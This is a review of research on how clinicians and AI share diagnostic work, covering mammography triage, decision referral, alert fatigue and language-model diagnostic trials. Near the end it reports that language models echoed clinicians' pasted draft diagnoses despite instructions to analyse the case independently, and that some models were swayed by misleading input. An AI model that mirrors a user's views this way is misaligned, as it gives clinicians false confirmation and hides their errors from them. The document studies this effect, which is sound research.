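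Checking the report as soon as the doctor writes it would remove most of the delay. *Artificial Intelligence‐Based Detection of Colonic Angiodysplasia Can Improve Endoscopic Reporting Consistency* proposes this for angiodysplasia, a cluster of abnormal blood vessels in the bowel. During an endoscopy, an AI saves images of any angiodysplasia it detects. A language model then reads the doctor's report and shows her the saved images if she has not mentioned the finding. So far, the researchers have only simulated this with recorded videos.

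Correcting a report does not ensure that the patient's doctor sees the change. *The rules of actionable reporting* describes a poll of 96 delegates at a European radiology congress in 2026, in which 45% had no formal policy for alerting the doctor who requested the scan. Only 53% said they would separately communicate an unexpected cancer.

### Alert fatigue

In the worked example, 138 of the 144 alerts are false, so a reviewer who rejects every alert is right 96% of the time but recovers no cancers. As she learns that most alerts are wrong, she may start to dismiss them without looking properly. If she then accepts only two of the six correct alerts, the number of reviews per cancer doubles to 72, even though the AI has not changed.

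Zia and colleagues saw a risk of this when their hospital tried the software on new scans. It flagged 220 of 1,446 scans, and 40 of those flags were false. Many of the correct flags were useless because they were for inpatients whose bleeds the staff already knew about. The manufacturer responded by labelling repeat flags "follow-up". Nine of the 26 radiologists who answered a survey did not use the software, though this may be partly because the hospital had installed it on separate computers instead of their own workstations.

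Radiologists may also become more willing to accept AI findings over time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) tracked more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced AI for diagnosing pulmonary embolism. The system's radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive results at first and 12% by the second year. They may have learned when to trust the AI, or begun to check it less.

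Results from Northwell suggest that fewer rejections of AI findings are not always an improvement. Iversen (2026), in *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists*, reports that when the AI flagged an embolism and the radiologist did not, expert reviewers agreed with the radiologist 85.6% of the time, so the radiologist had missed an embolism in about one in seven of these cases. If radiologists elsewhere are right as often when they reject an AI finding, a large drop in rejections would lead to many more false diagnoses of embolism.

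### Who should review the alert

When an alert prompts a clinician to reconsider a decision she has already made, she may keep it, as the veterinary radiologists usually did. Radiologists in PRAIM also reviewed their own decisions, but they accepted 48% of alerts.

One likely reason is that PRAIM's alerts were rare and reserved for very high AI scores. Accepting an alert also committed the radiologist to little, because it only sent the examination to the consensus conference, which recalled about half of the women. Radiologists might be more reluctant to accept an alert if doing so led straight to a recall or a public correction of their report.

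A different reviewer has no earlier decision to defend but may lack information the first clinician had. The Dutch vendor's radiologist could not see patients' earlier X-rays. Hospital radiologists rejected 12 of the 47 findings this reviewer forwarded, three of them because they were already known and had not changed.

Reviewers new to a case also reject correct AI alerts. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, AI replaced the second reader and 22 readers arbitrated 8,732 examinations. They removed many of the AI's false alarms, but also rejected its alerts for some women whose cancers were found before or at their next screening.

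Adding a second reviewer reduces false alarms further but gives a correct alert another chance to be dismissed. If each reviewer recognises 80% of true misses and their errors are independent, both will recognise only 64%. In the American screening system, the specialist advises the radiologist who first cleared the woman, but that radiologist makes the final decision. The radiologist benefits from a colleague's opinion but may still defend the original answer. None of these studies randomly assigned alerts to the original reader or a colleague, so it remains unclear which would find more of the missed disease.

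## Dividing cases between AI and human readers

In safety-net review, a clinician still has to weigh an AI result against her own judgement, and she may accept a false alert or reject a correct one. Decision referral avoids that step because the AI alone decides the cases where its confidence is high, and clinicians read the rest without seeing any AI result.

### Two thresholds

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, proposed this design for mammography. Their AI gives each examination a score between 0 and 1, and two thresholds sort the scores:

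- Below the lower threshold, the AI clears the woman.
- Above the upper threshold, the AI recalls her or, in the German programme, sends her examination to the consensus conference.
- Between the two, a radiologist reads the examination with no AI score or mark on the screen.

The AI's advice can neither mislead nor help the reader on referred cases, and its answer stands on all other cases, whether it is right or wrong. The helpful and harmful revision rates are in effect both 0% for referred cases and both 100% for the rest. The AI's accuracy therefore matters only for the scores it decides, and it should decide a range of scores only if its errors in that range are fewer, or less harmful, than a reader's would be.

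### Ten thousand mammograms

Suppose two radiologists screen 10,000 women and together find 60 cancers, and one of them working alone would find 52 of those. The table shows the results if that one radiologist works with decision referral.

| AI score | Women | Cancers | Radiologist alone finds | Decision referral finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the lower threshold | 6,000 | 1.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Between the thresholds | 3,760 | 16.2 | 12 | 12 |
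| Above the upper threshold | 240 | 42 | 39 | 42 |
| All | 10,000 | 60 | 52 | 54 |

On average, the AI clears 1.8 women with cancer, but the radiologist would have missed some of those cancers too, so only about one fewer cancer is detected as a result. In the top range, the AI recalls three women whose cancers she would have missed. Specificity can also rise, because the AI raises no false alarms among the 6,000 women it clears. But it recalls 198 healthy women in the top range, some of whom she would have cleared.

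The comparison is less favourable for a programme with two radiologists. Together they would have found all 60 cancers, so the programme loses the full 1.8 if neither reads the cleared examinations. If only one uses decision referral, the other still reads every examination and may catch the cancers the AI missed.

Two radiologists sometimes both miss a cancer. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites German figures in which screening with double reading detected about 70% to 72% of cancers. At that rate, if screening detected 60 cancers, about 25 more would be found later. If five of those 25 were among the 6,000 cleared women, two radiologists reading the whole group would have missed those five, compared with 6.8 missed by the AI.

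Among the 4,000 women the AI does not clear, the prevalence of cancer rises from 0.6% to about 1.5%. Once the AI also takes the 240 women with the highest scores, the prevalence among those left for the radiologist is only 0.4%. Her cases are harder than before, but cancer is no more common among them. Leibig and colleagues likewise expect the referred examinations to have about the same prevalence as screening as a whole.

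### Gains from an AI that is worse than the radiologists

Leibig and colleagues tested their design on past examinations from two German screening sites whose data were not used to train the AI. The test set had 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations, which they reweighted to match a real screening population. They had set the thresholds on other data, so "97% / 98%", for example, means that 97% of cancers in those other data scored above the lower threshold and 98% of healthy women scored below the upper one.

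| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Examinations correctly cleared by the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | |
| Decision referral, 95% / 99% | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Decision referral, 97% / 98% | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Decision referral, 99% / 95% | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

The AI alone was less accurate than the average radiologist on both measures, but the middle setting of decision referral beat the radiologist on both. This was possible because the AI was more accurate than the radiologists on the examinations it was confident about. Clearing nearly three-quarters of examinations reduced false alarms and barely changed sensitivity, while combining a more cautious lower threshold with a more aggressive upper one found more cancers but raised more false alarms.

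These results come from a simulation in which Leibig and colleagues combined the AI's decisions with decisions that radiologists had made years earlier in ordinary work, and assumed that nobody would overrule the AI. They included only cancers that screening had found, so one radiologist's 87.2% is a share of what two radiologists found together. This left out cancers that both had missed, whatever score the AI gave them. Vara, which makes the AI, funded the study.

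Their intended product also differs from the simulation. A radiologist would receive the cleared examinations as prefilled normal reports, and would see a warning about a high-scoring examination only after calling it unsuspicious. They argue that a radiologist who corrects the AI's mistakes can only improve the results, but she may also overrule the AI when it is right, and the radiologists in PRAIM rejected many warnings of this kind.

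### Learning which cases to refer

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a system that learns from past cases which AI scores mean a case should go to a clinician. It works with any existing AI that produces a score. For each past case, it needs the AI's score, the clinician's decision and the true diagnosis.

CoDoC refers the scores at which asking the clinician does more good than harm. If the AI would clear a patient with a given score, referral helps when:

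**λ × (share of diseased patients who have this score and whom the clinician flags) > (1 − λ) × (share of healthy patients who have this score and whom the clinician flags)**

The left side is the sensitivity gained by asking the clinician, and the right side is the specificity lost. The designer chooses λ between 0 and 1, and a higher value favours sensitivity. For scores at which the AI would flag the patient, the comparison is reversed, and the clinician helps by clearing healthy people.

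Past data rarely contain enough cases of disease to show exactly where the thresholds should go. CoDoC learned the British thresholds from 12,169 examinations, only 243 of them with cancer. With so few cancers, many pairs of thresholds perform equally well on the past cases but differently on new ones. CoDoC therefore smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores, which makes a few unusual cases less likely to determine the thresholds.

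Dvijotham and colleagues tested the system on past mammograms of 25,856 British women. Doctors had diagnosed breast cancer in 414 of them within 39 months of screening.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| First reader | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Two readers with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC with two readers, favouring sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC with two readers, favouring specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |
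| CoDoC with the first reader, favouring specificity | 64.4% | 96.5% |

The readers' sensitivity is far lower here than in the German data, mainly because the long follow-up adds cancers that nobody found at screening. Including those cancers makes this dataset a fairer test of what an AI misses.

When CoDoC referred uncertain cases to two readers, it could match their sensitivity with 66% less reading and fewer false alarms. Dvijotham and colleagues report 25% fewer, though the rounded specificities in the table imply about 20%.

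They also say that CoDoC with a single reader was more accurate than double reading while using only 15% of that reader's usual workload. This is generous because, although specificity was slightly higher than with double reading, sensitivity was 3.2 points lower, which means about 13 more of the 414 cancers were missed.

With chest X-rays from Bangladesh, the system reduced false alarms for only three of five commercial tuberculosis products. The team showed that no way of dividing the cases by score could have produced a significant improvement for the other two. Decision referral needs one range of scores where clinicians are clearly better than the AI and another where they are clearly worse, and some products do not have both.

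### The case against assisting the reader

These systems hide the AI's score on the cases where a reader might most want help. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) argues that hiding it is usually right. According to the paper, radiologists give AI predictions too little weight and treat them as independent of their own readings, even though both come from the same image. If these mistakes persist, it is better to give most cases to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone than to a radiologist with AI.

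The researchers tested this with 227 radiologists and the chest X-rays of 324 patients. The radiologists read the X-rays with or without the AI's probabilities, and with or without the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not use. They estimated the probability of each condition and decided whether it needed treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung) and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest. The researchers took the average opinion of five chest specialists as the correct answer.

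The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing the AI's probabilities brought the radiologists' estimates 18% closer to the AI's. It did not make them more accurate on average, and they took about 4% longer. The clinical history reduced their error by 4%, so they had useful information that the AI lacked.

The average combines benefits in some cases with harms in others. AI improved diagnoses when it gave a condition a probability near zero, and worsened them when it gave an intermediate probability. It also helped radiologists who were unsure on their own, but worsened the diagnoses of those who had been confident, and usually right, that the condition was absent.

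### Counting the same shadow twice

Agarwal and colleagues describe the radiologists' reasoning with an equation:

**log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(odds from her own reading)**

An ideal reader would have b and d equal to 1 and would count the AI's evidence only to the extent that it added to what she had already seen. In the best-fitting model, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, and radiologists ignored the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own.

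Suppose a condition is present in 20% of X-rays. A radiologist notices a faint haze, judges it probably harmless and puts the chance of disease at 10%. The AI shows 40%. Taken as independent evidence, this multiplies the odds of disease by about 2.7:

**(0.40 / 0.60) ÷ (0.20 / 0.80) ≈ 2.7**

With the estimated weights, her probability rises to about 16%. Part of the rise comes from d, which pulls every estimate toward 50% when d is below 1. But if the AI's 40% reflects only the haze she has already examined, her probability should not have changed.

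Giving the AI too little weight cannot explain the harm by itself. A reader who moves in the right direction but not far enough will sometimes fail to correct a mistake, but she will not abandon a decision she should have kept. Ignoring the overlap can move her in the wrong direction. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that this would happen in 22.5% of readings, and the radiologists did get worse with AI in those readings. They got better in the 25.1% of readings where ignoring the overlap would move them in the right direction without overshooting, and slightly worse in the remaining 52.4%, where they might overshoot. Weighted by how often they occurred, the gains and losses almost cancel out.

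The researchers then calculated who should decide each case, assuming that a radiologist's reading costs $10 and a false alarm does half as much harm as a missed finding. For airspace opacity, if a missed finding costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. As that cost rises, radiologists should take up to 51% of cases, most of them without AI. The division that minimised diagnostic errors also saved $4.90 per patient compared with having radiologists read every X-ray.

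### How well the premises hold

The claim that radiologists underweight AI is compatible with the evidence of automation bias. Underweighting means giving the AI less weight across all cases than its accuracy warrants. A reader who does this can still follow the AI's wrong advice in particular cases, as the dermatologists in the experiment by Küper and colleagues did.

The weight radiologists give to AI output may also change over time. The radiologists in this experiment had seen 50 examples of the AI's output and had little chance to learn when it was wrong. In the hospital system that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied, radiologists rejected far fewer of the AI's positive results by the second year. In Agarwal's experiment, 48% of readers improved with AI, so a rule that denies it to everyone would make some of them perform worse.

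The second premise depends on a model comparison that the team had not planned in advance. The conclusion about dividing cases is better supported because it is based on the accuracy radiologists achieved with and without AI, not on the equation.

Its practical assumptions are weaker. It treats each condition separately, but an X-ray with a confident AI prediction for one condition and an uncertain one for another would still need a reader, which could reduce the saving. It also assumes that radiologists would read a list of uncertain cases the same way they read the ordinary mix of cases in the experiment. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that people might expect a case to be harder or easier once they know that AI has sorted it.

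### The Swedish trial

In MASAI, the largest randomised trial of AI triage in breast screening, at least one radiologist read every mammogram. According to Lund University, the AI decided whether a second radiologist would also read it, and marked suspicious findings for the readers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one radiologist read mammograms with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

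Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results for almost 106,000 women in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Their main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers not detected at screening but diagnosed before the next round or within two years. The detection rates in the table come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper that also reports a 44% reduction in reading work.

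| | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial showed that AI-supported reading did not raise interval cancers by more than 20%, the limit the researchers had set in advance. The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the true effect could be anything from a large reduction to a modest increase. Fewer invasive interval cancers also occurred with AI (75 against 89), but this comparison was only descriptive.

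The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it does not show how many interval cancers AI prevented, because sensitivity rises when screening finds more cancers even if the number of interval cancers stays the same. Screen-detected and interval cancers together came to about 8.0 per 1,000 women with AI and 6.8 without it. Women were assigned to the groups at random, so both groups should have started with about the same number of cancers per 1,000. Most of the extra 1.2 are probably cancers that would otherwise have surfaced more than two years later, or never.

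The position paper describes finding the extra cancers as a benefit because most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Finding such cancers early may well save lives, but some small invasive tumours grow slowly. The next screening round would help settle this, because earlier detection should leave fewer cancers to find.

Showing readers AI output therefore does not always cause the harm seen in Agarwal's experiment. MASAI's AI marked places on the image that radiologists could check, whereas Agarwal's gave only probabilities. But MASAI had no group that received the same triage without the marks, so it cannot show whether the marks helped or hurt.

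### Examinations that nobody reads

A prospective study in Córdoba, Spain, went further than MASAI in that no radiologist read the low-risk mammograms. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that Esperanza Elías-Cabot and her colleagues published the results in March 2026. Radiologists read only about a third of the examinations. The cancer detection rate rose by 15% and the recall rate by almost as much, so the share of recalled women who had cancer stayed about the same.

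Radiologists must have found all of the extra cancers in the third of examinations they read, because the AI cleared the rest. Higher detection in that third does not measure how many cancers were in the other two-thirds. Those cancers will appear as interval cancers or at the next screening round, so a programme that leaves examinations unread cannot count its misses until then.

An earlier simulation from the same city had pointed toward this workflow. According to AuntMinnie, Raya-Povedano and colleagues applied an AI to 15,987 past examinations and modelled a programme in which nobody would read the least suspicious ones. *Deep Learning in Breast Cancer Imaging* describes a Swedish simulation that added a second threshold. Women who scored above it but whom two radiologists had cleared would get further imaging, such as MRI. Simulations like these can estimate how many known cancers an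 AI would clear, but not any rise in recalls caused by radiologists behaving differently, because the readings date from before the change.

Chest X-rays are harder to leave to AI alone than screening mammograms, partly because "normal" is harder to define. Screening mammograms are used to look for one disease, while a chest X-ray can show dozens of conditions, as well as old scars or a slightly enlarged heart that may or may not matter to the doctor who requested it. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* lists the definition of "normal" among the unsolved problems in Britain, along with the lack of any framework for who is responsible for an error.

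The number of abnormal X-rays an AI wrongly clears depends on how common abnormalities are where it is used, as well as on its error rate. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* reports that the share of abnormal chest X-rays ranges from 1% to 20% across studies. An AI that wrongly clears 3% of abnormal X-rays would miss 0.3 per 1,000 X-rays read at the low end and 6 at the high end.

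Keeping one human reading per image saves less work but catches some of these errors. In the retina simulation by Baek and colleagues, replacing one of the two first readers with AI required 46% to 49% fewer human readings. For diabetic retinopathy, the specialists corrected 17 to 20 of the AI's 37 misses, all of which would have gone uncorrected if nobody had read the photographs that the AI cleared.

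### What a reader can infer from the sorting

Decision referral protects readers from anchoring only if they cannot see how the AI scored the case. A worklist that labels an examination "low risk" still anchors them, even with no mark on the image. In MASAI, a radiologist who knew that she was the only reader could infer that the score was below 10, so being the only reader was as reassuring as seeing a low score.

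Prefilled normal reports can also obscure who made the decision. They save a radiologist little time if she reads the images as carefully as before. If she signs after only a glance, she has in effect let the AI decide, but her signature suggests that a person checked. Openly leaving the examination unread at least makes it clear that the AI made the decision.

Even without labels, radiologists who know how the system works will realize that the AI cleared none of the cases on their list. This does less harm than a score because it is true of every case, so it cannot push a reader toward a particular answer on any one of them. It might still make radiologists more likely to recall patients, which is one possible reason for the rise in recalls in Córdoba.

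### When patients, scanners or software change

The thresholds work as intended only if a score means the same thing at each hospital as it did in the data used to set them. Baek and colleagues used thresholds that the developers had chosen to give the AI 99% sensitivity. On the study's photographs, its sensitivity was 99.4% for blocked retinal veins but only 93.1% for diabetic retinopathy and 92.9% for macular degeneration. The AI therefore missed about 7% of eyes with macular degeneration, when the target allowed 1%.

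Google's mammography AI had a similar problem. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial run at 12 British sites, where the AI processed 9,266 cases without affecting patient care. The data differed enough from the earlier retrospective study's data that the team had to recalibrate the threshold.

An update can have the same effect, even if it improves the software. In the Norwegian comparison of two versions of Transpara, the product used in MASAI, the newer one gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. The share of interval cancers given that score stayed at about 45%. Under MASAI's rule, the newer version would send more of the detectable cancers to two radiologists, but a hospital could not assume its old threshold for leaving examinations unread was still safe.

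Such failures are hard to notice because nobody looks at the cases where they occur. If sensitivity at the lower threshold in the worked example fell from 97% to 91%, the AI would clear 5.4 women with cancer per 10,000 screened instead of 1.8. A hospital might have radiologists read a random 5% of the cleared examinations, or 300 per 10,000 screened. The drop in sensitivity would raise the number of cancers in that sample only from about 0.1 to 0.3, so it could take years to detect.

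Monitoring the AI's scores gives an earlier warning. If the AI starts clearing 70% of women instead of 60% after a scanner is replaced, the hospital can see the change within days and send every examination to a radiologist until it has checked the threshold. A stable share is less informative, because the AI could be clearing the same number of women but wrongly clearing more of them.

### Readers who see fewer easy cases

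Removing the easiest cases also changes the work of the people who read the rest. In breast screening, they would lose the plainly normal images, which give them a standard for judging doubtful ones and teach trainees what normal tissue looks like. More than 98 in 100 of the women whose images they read would still be healthy, even when the prevalence of cancer in that group rises to 1.5%.

The mix of normal and abnormal images can change far more in a hospital. If 200 of 1,000 chest X-rays are abnormal and the AI clears 480 normal ones and 6 abnormal ones, radiologists read the remaining 514, of which 38% are abnormal. Radiologists who get used to finding abnormalities this often may search longer and miss less, as the experiments on rare targets suggest, but they may also report more disease that isn't there. The simulations by Leibig's and Dvijotham's teams could not detect either effect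 because their radiologists had read ordinary worklists.

The share of reading time saved is also smaller than the share of cases cleared. If cleared examinations took 25 seconds to read and referred ones took 34, as unmarked and heavily marked examinations did in the Nottingham study, clearing 60% of examinations would save about 52% of the reading time. The remaining hours would include few easy cases to give readers a rest.

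Returning some cleared examinations to the worklist without a label would both provide the random check and keep radiologists reading normal cases. In the worked example, though, the 300 examinations in a 5% sample would make up only about 7% of what radiologists read. A larger sample would give them more practice with normal cases but would add back some of the work that decision referral was meant to save.

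## Clinicians and language models: who reasons first

An imaging AI analyses the same pixels whatever the radiologist thinks of them. A large language model, a system that generates text in response to text, usually works from the clinician's account of the patient, which she often gives after forming an opinion. Anchoring can therefore occur in both directions, with her opinion influencing the model's answer as well as the answer influencing her judgement.

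### How a list of diagnoses differs from a mark

A mark on a mammogram flags one place as suspicious, and the radiologist can check it by looking there. A language model usually returns a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain the patient's symptoms, with reasons for each. These reasons can make a wrong answer harder to dismiss, because the patient details in them may all be true. Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent, confident text makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that had tested this directly.

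The format of the model's answer also matters. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures behind the earlier finding that radiologists do best with step-by-step reasoning. When the model's leading diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw a list of five possibilities gave that diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time, depending on whether the explanation was sound. Those who saw a single answer did so 25% to 31% of the time, and those who saw step-by-step reasoning 30%. These rates are not fully comparable, because the model was wrong on seven of the 20 cases in the list format and on only four or five in the others.

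Clinicians often tell a language model what they already think. In *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) watched and interviewed 12 clinicians as they worked through complex written cases. The clinicians mostly used the model to look things up or confirm an idea. They scanned the output for one confirming detail and moved on.

A clinician's opinion can also reach the model without being stated. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI listened to every conversation and suggested diagnoses, but the doctors saw its suggestions in only about half of them. Seeing the suggestions helped overall, raising the share of consultations in which the doctor's final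 list of up to three diagnoses included the right one from 62% to 75%.

When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 56% of consultations where the doctor could see the suggestion and 39% where the doctor could not, a difference that was not statistically significant. Much of this agreement would therefore have happened even if doctors had not seen the suggestion, perhaps because doctor and AI worked from the same conversation. For example, a doctor who suspects a stomach ulcer may ask about meals and painkillers but not breathlessness, which leaves the AI little evidence of a clot in the lung.

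### Physicians with deliberately wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in summer 2025. The 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) alongside ordinary resources. For half of the physicians, the team had deliberately inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically.

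| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages include three cases on which both groups received unaltered advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the loss on the other three was twice as large, about 28 points for reasoning and 37 for the leading diagnosis. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read the wrong advice may have been larger still.

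The trial had no group without AI, so the loss may combine the harm from wrong advice with the missing benefit of good advice, as in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. All the physicians took the course, so the trial cannot show whether the training helped, only that it was not enough. In a follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians faced similar errors, and those who also saw accuracy ratings scored 7.6 points higher.

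### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

Some language models look up documents and cite them so that clinicians can check the answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested such a system with 46 physicians in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each question, the physicians saw the model's answer with passages from guidelines and a textbook, judged whether each passage supported the model's answer, and could then change their own.

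Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, with 110 helpful and 23 harmful revisions in 736 decisions. Physicians switched to the model's answer in 64% of the 171 decisions where they were wrong and it was right, and gave up their own answer in 35% of the 48 where they were right and it was wrong. Both rates are far higher than among the dermatologists in the experiment by Küper and colleagues. The net gain was large because cases where the model was right and the physician wrong were more than three times as common as the reverse.

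The revisions depended heavily on the citations:

| | At least one passage seemed supportive | No passage seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: she switched | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, model wrong: she gave up her answer | 15 of 23 (65%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

A passage can be about the right disease or drug without showing that the model's answer is correct. Chanda and colleagues think the physicians often missed this distinction. But good and bad citations were not assigned at random, and the physicians rated the passages after seeing the model's answer. A physician who was already inclined to switch may have been more willing to call a passage supportive. The lower row is also based on only 48 decisions.

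### A trial of both orders

Access to a capable model does not guarantee better diagnoses. An earlier trial, reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), gave some physicians GPT-4 and others only ordinary resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

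Some of the same researchers then built a more structured system, a customised version of GPT-4, and tested it with the earlier cases and scoring. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, randomly assigned 70 American clinicians, nearly all in internal medicine, to use the system either before or after answering each case. The 27 clinicians in the AI-first group pasted the case into the system and read its analysis before answering. The 43 in the AI-second group answered with ordinary resources, such as medical references and Google, then pasted the case and their answers into the system and could revise their answers.

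In both groups, the model could also produce a synthesis that criticised each diagnosis and listed where the model and the clinician agreed or disagreed. Physicians who did not know which group an answer came from scored its suggested diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary resources | 75% |
| AI second | 82% |
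| AI first | 85% |
| Model alone | 87% |

Clinicians who used the AI in either order scored higher than those who used ordinary resources. The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the researchers had designed the trial to detect a ten-point difference. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference (1.1 to 16). The order made no clear difference to how well clinicians listed the evidence.

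The AI-first group may have done better because its clinicians were readier to use the AI's analysis, having read it before committing to an answer. The analysis itself may also have been better, because the AI produced it without being given a clinician's answer.

The baseline of 75% comes from the first answers of the AI-second group, so their improvement to 82% includes any benefit of looking at the case again. In that group, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. (These add up to 147, one more than the 146 cases the trial reports.) The rises were also larger than the falls. Each case was worth up to four points, and clinicians gained 102 points in total and lost 13. Eleven of the 12 falls were of a single point. Because the score combines the diagnosis with the choice of tests, a fall does not necessarily mean that a clinician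 gave up a correct diagnosis.

Everett and colleagues did not plant wrong advice, so their trial cannot show which order is safer when the AI is wrong. The model alone scored 12 points higher than the clinicians alone, so following its advice more closely usually helps. But the order that leads clinicians to follow the advice more closely could also do the most damage when the model is wrong, as the imaging experiments on reading first suggest. A trial could test this by comparing both orders with planted errors like those Qazi and colleagues used.

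Evidence from real clinics is scarce. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which some physicians received a language model's report before a consultation. Their notes did not differ detectably from those of physicians who received no report, either overall or in the diagnoses, tests and treatments recorded. This is evidence against physicians copying the reports wholesale, but wrong reports could still have misled physicians in a few cases without detectably changing the average.

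### When the model anchors on the clinician

While running the trial, Everett and colleagues noticed that the AI seemed to repeat what clinicians had written. They sampled 29 cases from each group and compared the AI's list of five diagnoses with the three that a clinician in the AI-second group had first proposed for the same case.

| The AI's analysis contained | AI first | AI second |
|---|---|---|
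| All three of the clinician's diagnoses | 3% | 48% |
| All of the clinician's next steps | 24% | 52% |

The AI-first column shows how often the AI's and clinician's diagnoses would match by coincidence, because that AI had not seen the clinician's answers. In the AI-second group, nearly half of the AI's five-diagnosis lists included three that the clinician had already thought of.

The researchers had tried to prevent this by instructing the model to analyse the case before considering the clinician's input. But the clinician had pasted her answers into the same message, and a language model generates its output from all the text it is given, including passages it has been told to ignore.

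A model's agreement with a physician is less informative when the model has seen her draft diagnosis and tends to repeat it. Suppose a physician's leading diagnosis is right in 60 of 100 cases. A model that has not seen her draft puts the same diagnosis first in 48 of those 60 cases and in 8 of the 40 where she is wrong. A model that has seen her draft does so in 57 of the 60 and 28 of the 40.

| | Model has not seen her draft | Model has seen her draft |
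|---|---|---|
| Cases where they agree | 56 | 85 |
| Share of those in which she is right | 86% | 67% |
| Her errors that the model contradicts | 32 of 40 | 12 of 40 |

Agreement with the first model should raise the clinician's confidence from 60% to 86%, while agreement with the second should raise it only to 67%. But she cannot tell from the text which model she is using. If she treats the second model as an independent opinion, she counts her own judgement twice. She also loses most of the warnings that could have led her to correct a mistake.

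### What misleading and expert input do to a model

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured this effect without involving clinicians directly. They took 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and tested eight models in 21 settings, which differed mainly in how much reasoning the model did before answering. Each setting produced 20 answers per case under three conditions:

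- The model received only the case.
- It also received an expert's list of possible diagnoses, which included the right one, and suitable next steps.
- It received the same list without the right diagnosis, together with poor next steps that an inexperienced clinician might suggest.

The model had instructions to analyse the case independently in all three conditions. Misleading input reduced the share of answers whose list included the right diagnosis by 5.4 percentage points on average, but the models differed greatly:

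| Model | Change with misleading input |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −29.8 points |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | −17.2 points |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | −10.4 points |
| GPT-5 with more reasoning | −1.7 to −4.4 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.6 to −4.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.7 to +0.2 points |

The drop was statistically significant in 14 of the 21 settings. A hospital therefore cannot assume that if one model resists a clinician's mistakes, another will too. GPT-4o was among the most easily swayed, so newer models may produce less repetition than the GPT-4 model did in the trial by Everett and colleagues.

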